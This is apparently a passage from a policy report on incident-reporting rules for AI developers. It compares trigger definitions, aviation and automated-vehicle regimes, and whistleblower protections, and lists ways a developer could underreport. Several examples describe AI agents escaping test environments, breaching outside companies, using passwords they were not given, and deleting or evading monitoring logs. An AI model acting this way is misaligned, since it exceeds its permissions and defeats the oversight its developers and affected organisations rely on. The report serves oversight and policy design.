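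A companion study comes closer to comparing a vague duty with a clear one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure* (2019) describes 192 attacks on 120 companies. The companies withheld 33 of these attacks until outsiders exposed them, and in those cases top executives sold unusual amounts of stock before investors learned of the attack. The researchers found no such selling before voluntary disclosures. Managers were less likely to withhold attacks and trade on them if their company was incorporated in a state that required notice to the attorney general. California, for example, required notice of any breach affecting the private information of more than 500 people.

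A threshold of 500 people leaves much less room for argument than "material", so this is some evidence that companies withhold fewer attacks when reporting duties are clear. It does not isolate the effect of clarity, because the state laws also gave companies another authority to answer to, and companies choose where to incorporate. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few withheld attacks.

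### How a developer could underreport

An incident can be lost before anyone checks whether it meets a definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system failed, record it and pass the record on. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. A developer controls most of the early filters for events inside its own systems. The table separates what is known about AI developers from what is only predicted from their incentives.

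| Form of underreporting | At AI developers | Closest documented behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing or not looking | Predicted | Searches that missed incidents, with no sign of intent |
| Not writing down a conclusion | Predicted | Deleting interaction logs after a short time |
| Calling an event part of an evaluation | Predicted | Conflicting readings of California's exclusion |
| Splitting one event into several | Predicted | Bank customers who split cash deposits |
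| Delaying "discovery" | Delays documented, deliberate delay not | Companies that knew of cyberattacks and kept quiet |

Incomplete searches for incidents are well documented, though there is no public evidence that a frontier developer skipped a test to avoid a report. Anthropic's first search missed a hacking incident, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that the company's monitoring does not cover all internal use. Data from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity by escaped agents back from May 2026 to March, and possibly to November 2025. Honest companies can therefore undercount incidents, and a company that preferred not to know about them could find fewer by searching less.

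**Not writing down a conclusion.** Suppose the engineer in the invented password test had told colleagues about the login, but nobody had written that the agent broke its instructions. The company could later say it never reached that conclusion. This would help the company most where the reporting deadline runs from its own determination. New York and Illinois limit the tactic by also counting the deadline from when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But the regulator still needs evidence of what the engineer saw, and the logs that would show it may have been deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that many developers and deployers do not keep interaction logs for long, which it attributes to storage costs and privacy policies.

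A company could use California's exclusion for evaluations by describing the purpose of an exercise more broadly after seeing the result. For instance, it could say that a database repair task was really a test of whether the agent would hide its mistakes. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this to avoid reporting an event, but the conflicting readings of the exclusion after the Hugging Face breach suggest that one could try.

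US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Takáts describes how launderers break large deposits into smaller ones to stay below the limit. AI developers could similarly split one event into several where a law counts the harm from a single incident. If agents caused $1.5 billion in damage at three companies, a developer might describe three incidents of $500 million each, all below California's billion-dollar threshold. The precise threshold causes this problem, but the vague boundary of a "single incident" makes splitting easier to defend.

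OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare portal, and noticed agents breaking internet rules weeks before it linked them to Hugging Face. Slow or careless investigation could explain both delays. A company could also delay on purpose by keeping an inquiry formally open, especially in California, where the reporting deadline starts at "discovery", which is undefined. An outsider would need internal messages to tell whether a delay was deliberate.

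Public databases cannot show how common any of this is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US securities regulators. Its incidents come from media coverage, so it misses events that journalists never heard about. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. When a filing did not mention a relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

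### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal a finding that their company would prefer to keep quiet. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

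The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within the working norms of the time. They worry that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and unsure where the limits are. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI has repeatedly denied the allegation.

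The public record does not show which account is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive material, since details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Dismissing someone for breaking a clear policy would reveal little about how the company treats safety findings, but the two sides disagree about whether the policy was clear. If employees cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed, the careful ones will say less, and *d* will fall even if nobody at the company intends it.

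## Drafting a definition and checking how it is applied

Better wording can leave a developer with fewer findings to argue about, but some will always be in doubt. The handling of those findings depends on who can check the developer's decision and what the developer stands to lose by reporting.

### Four ways to write the trigger

| Form | Existing example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
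| Closed list | California's four kinds of critical safety incident | Staff can check each item in turn | Misses whatever the drafters did not foresee |
| General standard | "Substantial risk" in the US chemicals law | Covers new kinds of danger | Companies can argue about where it begins |
| List with a catch-all | The FDA's definition of a serious adverse event | The list settles the common cases | The catch-all is as vague as a general standard |
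| Two tiers | The US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Doubtful events cost little to report | Companies will argue about which tier applies |

A closed list doesn't have to require harm. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, don't require harm. The harder problem is foreseeing what to list. A drafter in 2024 would hardly have thought to include agents improvising a message board inside their developer's systems, which was one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI.

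A catch-all can cover events that a list omits, but courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. If the list consists of deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, "any other event of comparable gravity" would probably not include the theft of a model's weights. Events that should be reported before anyone is hurt therefore need to be listed explicitly.

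Arnold and Llerena favour a version of the two-tier approach. They would require reports on a wider range of events where the reports are as short as those state laws now require, and keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes another version, in which companies would have to report deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while the lower tier, near misses, would be voluntary. This version would be easier to pass into law, but companies have a poor record of voluntary disclosure. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

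### What European aviation law lists

European aviation law combines a list of occurrences that must be reported with a channel for voluntary reports. Regulation 376/2014 requires reports of occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety, and a Commission regulation of 2015 lists them. The list includes any rejected take-off, any runway incursion (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be) and the wrong type of fuel. A crew that abandons a take-off because of a false warning light still has to report it, and nobody has to estimate how close the aircraft came to crashing. Some items require more judgment, such as wrong navigation data that "could have endangered" the aircraft.

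Individuals as well as companies must report. Pilots, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report, usually to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and normally finish the analysis within three months. Anyone can report other hazards voluntarily.

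The regulation also protects the people who report. Employers generally may not punish staff over what they report, and states may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only through a report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, treats this as proof that reporting can be mandatory without punishing the reporter, and suggests something similar for the EU AI Act.

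The form of the list would transfer to AI fairly well. "Any outbound connection from a test environment meant to have none" and "any use of a password the agent was not given" are as definite as a rejected take-off. Drafting a complete list would be harder, because all airlines take off and land in much the same way, while each developer builds its own test environments. The protection transfers less easily. In aviation it mainly helps a pilot or mechanic who may have made a mistake. The state AI laws put the duty on a company, so the nearest equivalent would protect the engineer who reports a breach. A legislature would need separate reasons to protect the company.

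### Automated vehicles and the Cruise report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies must report a crash, whether or not the software caused it, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash met a listed condition, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, including through a customer complaint or a news report. Companies report minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

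NHTSA's relaxed version of the order took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the listed crashes. A driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed, and minor crashes of automated vehicles count only if the damage exceeds $1,000. The longer deadline seems harmless, since few investigators learn much in a day. Dropping the towing condition is more serious, because a crash can wreck a car without setting off an airbag. Even under the original order, companies' crash counts were not comparable, because a carmaker whose vehicles constantly send it data learns of crashes that a competitor never hears about, and so appears more dangerous.

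Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, followed the reporting trigger and met the deadline, but its report was incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, staff already knew about the dragging, but neither that report nor a follow-up mentioned it.

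California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find a plan to deceive them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

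The order called for an account of what happened after the crash as well as before it, so vagueness does not explain the omission. A different form might have helped. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends fixed categories in place of narrative text, mainly to protect privacy. If the form had included the question "Did the vehicle move after the impact?", Cruise would have had to either tell the truth or lie outright. But fixed questions cover only the facts their designer thought of, so unexpected events need a narrative. Sidhu and colleagues list how to balance the two as an open problem.

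An AI reporting form could at least include questions about whether the agent kept acting after the first breach, whether it reached anything outside the company, and whether staff had seen similar behaviour before. The last question would have made it hard for OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach without mentioning what its staff saw in May.

### Checking decisions not to report

A developer's reports don't show a regulator the events the developer chose to leave out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends instead on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

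The simplest remedy is a log of events that staff judged not reportable. US device makers already keep such files. For the invented password test, the entry might record that an agent used an administrator's account on 1 March and that the company did not report it because no outside system was involved. It might also record who made that decision and where the original records are. *Deviant Machines* argues that an adequate reporting regime would need to count contained cases as well as failures, and a log would make that possible.

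An inspector could check a random sample of the log. Suppose a developer logs 400 events in a year and wrongly excludes 40 of them from reporting. An inspector who reads 40 random entries has only about a 1% chance of missing every mistake. If the developer wrongly excluded just four, that chance rises to about 66%. Sampling will therefore expose frequent wrongful exclusions but will often miss a single serious concealment, and it can't detect an event that nobody logged.

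To check how a definition is applied, an inspector needs the underlying records. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow a report. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 does call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and root-cause analysis, but it is voluntary.

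**Outside audits.** The White House's task force and company leaders agreed on 3 December to set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The agreement is not binding. An auditor could test a developer's reporting decisions, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can limit what the auditor sees. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of the events around the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they check.

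SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company broke the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

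Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The engineer who read the log in the password test might not qualify, because repairing databases is not a risk-management job. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed probably had jobs of the right kind, but METR, a private evaluator, is not among the permitted recipients. Still, "illusion" is too strong, because other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. That protection is weakest where the reporting rule is narrow, because a company that doesn't disclose an event the law doesn't cover has broken no reporting duty, and its employee has no violation to report.

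New York's RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections that most comparable frameworks contain, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak whistleblower protection and the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

Arnold and Llerena expect that officials will often not know which details they need until after a serious event, so they want officials to have investigative powers. The EU's AI Office already used such a power when it found the two companies' disclosures about their incidents inadequate. The shortness of California's report form would matter less if the state could require companies to answer follow-up questions.

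### Leaving the definition to a regulator

AI changes faster than legislatures act, which is a reason to let an agency update the list. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general some power to make rules. The final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Arnold and Llerena want narrow rulemaking powers over incident reports, partly so that an agency can drop kinds of event once they are well understood.

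Delegation can delay reporting if the agency is slow. Congress passed a law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022 and left the details to rulemaking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Infrastructure companies had no duty to report under that law while they waited for the final rule. An AI law could avoid this delay by including a list that applies from the first day and that the agency may amend. The European aviation list shows that the duty to report and the details can be in separate documents, with the details in the one that is easier to change.

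### Rewards for candour, and the case against them

Confidentiality is the easiest reward to offer. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that state officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. Sharing is useful because a state emergency office can do little about a dangerous model alone. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws, such as Illinois's, that restrict the sharing of developers' assessments of internal use, which may contain the most important information.

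Some regimes also limit how authorities can use a report. American pilots can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, the Federal Aviation Administration waives fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within 10 days. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

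Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that at a meeting in mid-November, the White House's task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents. A month earlier, the task force had warned AI companies of consequences for staying silent. Reuters' account of the meeting concerned infrastructure companies under attack, so it is unclear how far AI developers can rely on the advice. Developers would also want more permanent protection. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that the liability protections for sharing software vulnerabilities would lapse at the end of that month unless Congress acted. The law behind them was later due to expire in December.

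Critics can object that such protection shields wrongdoing. A company that had ignored obvious dangers could report early and in confidence, then keep its report from being used in court. California's attorney general uses OpenAI's disclosures about disabled monitoring as evidence in his lawsuit, and a broad protection would have excluded them.

A narrower protection would keep the report out of court but leave the logs and messages available. That answers only part of the objection, because victims who never hear of an event cannot ask for its records. A separate duty to tell the affected party would solve this problem. A company should also lose the protection if its report is late or omits something important it knew, so Cruise would not have been protected. Kolt and colleagues similarly consider sanctions for misreporting alongside safe harbours.

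The response to the EPA's audit of chemical companies is the best evidence that protection can draw reports from companies, not just pilots. But that audit capped penalties for what companies reported and left them exposed to full penalties for whatever they omitted. A safe harbour without that threat would give companies less reason to report.

A more modest option is to reward early reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests regulatory "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses. For example, a regulator might halve a later fine for a fault the firm had disclosed, while victims would keep their right to sue. California's maximum fine is so low that this discount would hardly influence a large developer.

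### Where the main proposals differ

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes the most detailed recommendations on incident reporting. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the more serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan repairs, and there would be a check that they had made the repairs. The brief also calls for a trial of safe harbours and for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face.

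Arnold and Llerena agree about internal use but select events differently. They would choose those most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events or signs of advanced biological or hacking skill. If agents made the same blocked escape attempt 1,000 times, each could be a near miss under GovAI's approach, but under Arnold and Llerena's test the attempts would no longer be of interest once officials understood the cause. A surprising result in a biology test would interest Arnold and Llerena even if it came nowhere near causing an accident. Their test follows the purpose of reporting more closely, but near misses are easier to recognise because developers don't have to guess what officials don't yet know.

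They also differ on how quickly companies should report and whether reports should name the company. Arnold and Llerena would allow a relaxed schedule for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. If a prompt full report would interfere with repairs, the company could send a simple notice first. They would also let companies aggregate and anonymize reports. GovAI emphasizes early reports and follow-up, and a regulator can't check whether a company has fixed a fault without knowing which company reported it. Anonymity therefore suits statistics on minor events better than reports of serious incidents.

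The Carnegie Endowment's report, *Trust but Verify*, led by Scott Singer, is more accepting of SB 53's structure. It supports letting companies design their own risk practices while public bodies verify their claims. It treats how to triage incident information as a decision California must make early, and recommends that the state ensure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to do the triage. Carnegie concentrates on making the existing law work, whereas GovAI would change what the law requires. California can act on some of Carnegie's recommendations now, but better triage won't produce reports of events that SB 53 leaves out.

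### Cost and volume

Harmless events far outnumber harmful ones. In hospital studies cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% caused minor injury and fewer than 1% caused serious injury. A hospital that reported only serious injuries would leave out over 99% of these events. Reporting every event would produce more than 100 reports for each serious injury. Over-reporting is a real danger, as shown by the many uninformative reports from cancer drug trials.

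Two tiers reduce it because most reports are short. OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose a short notice takes two hours of staff time and a full report 200, and that eight of 80 events need both:

80 × 2 + 8 × 200 = 1,760 hours

That is about one employee's working year. Full reports on all 80 would take 16,000 hours, or about nine employees working for a year. These hours are guesses, and a lawyer's review could double them. Even then, the cost would be small for a company with revenue above $500 million, though it could be a real burden for a small developer.

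The receiving agency would get about two notices per working day if six developers each sent 80 a year. It would get about 22 if each sent 920, the number of small breaches that one search of Anthropic's transcripts might have produced. The FDA receives more than 2,000 malfunction reports a day. An agency could therefore handle this volume if the notices are brief and it has the staff to read them, though the EPA's backlog shows that an agency can lack the staff.

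### A two-tier definition applied to five findings

The definition below is illustrative. A developer would file a full report if it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that one of these had happened:

- someone without permission, or a model, accessed or copied a frontier model's weights;
- its model entered an outside organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission;
- its model disabled, evaded or altered the developer's monitoring, unless a person had approved that specific action or a test was designed to elicit it;
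- its model's output or actions contributed to a death or serious injury.

A first notice would be due within 72 hours and the rest within 30 days. The developer would send short notices in a monthly batch for lesser events:

- a model used an account, tool or network connection that it had not been given;
- a model sent an outsider a message, form or payment that nobody had asked it to send;
- a test result led the developer to delay, restrict or cancel a release, or the developer released a model that had failed its own release test.

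If the developer was unsure whether an event needed a full report, it would send a short notice within 72 hours explaining why it was unsure. Anything else that staff considered would go in the log. The definition leaves out the federal near-miss test of a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk, because developers would have to estimate that risk themselves. The definition would require a full report on the Hugging Face breach and a short notice about the 20 visa applications.

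| Invented finding | Result | Still disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens the store holding a model's weights, and the logs do not show whether anything left | Full report | No, because access is enough |
| An agent told to free disk space deletes a week of monitoring logs | Full report | No, because nobody approved that deletion |
| The agent in the password test logs in as an administrator | Short notice | No, because it had not been given that account |
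| A model's deception rate rises in a test, and its release slips by three weeks, which the company blames on a shortage of servers | Short notice, if the test contributed to the delay | Yes |
| A user dies after taking a dose that a chatbot recommended and a pharmacist approved | Full report, if the chatbot contributed | Yes |

People would argue at length about whether the deleted logs fall under California's deception category. Under the definition drafted here, the developer has to establish only what the agent deleted and whether a person had approved the deletion.

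The dispute over the delayed release is about the company's motives. Internal messages might settle it, but filing a notice takes two hours, so an honest company has little reason to argue against filing one.

The death is harder to classify. One reader will say that the user relied on the pharmacist, and another that the user would never have asked about that dose without the chatbot. Replacing "contributed to" with "came before" would remove the doubt, but the developer of a popular chatbot would then have to report many deaths unrelated to it. If the wording stays, the developer would have to send a short notice within 72 hours, and an official with power to demand the conversation could then decide whether a full report was due.
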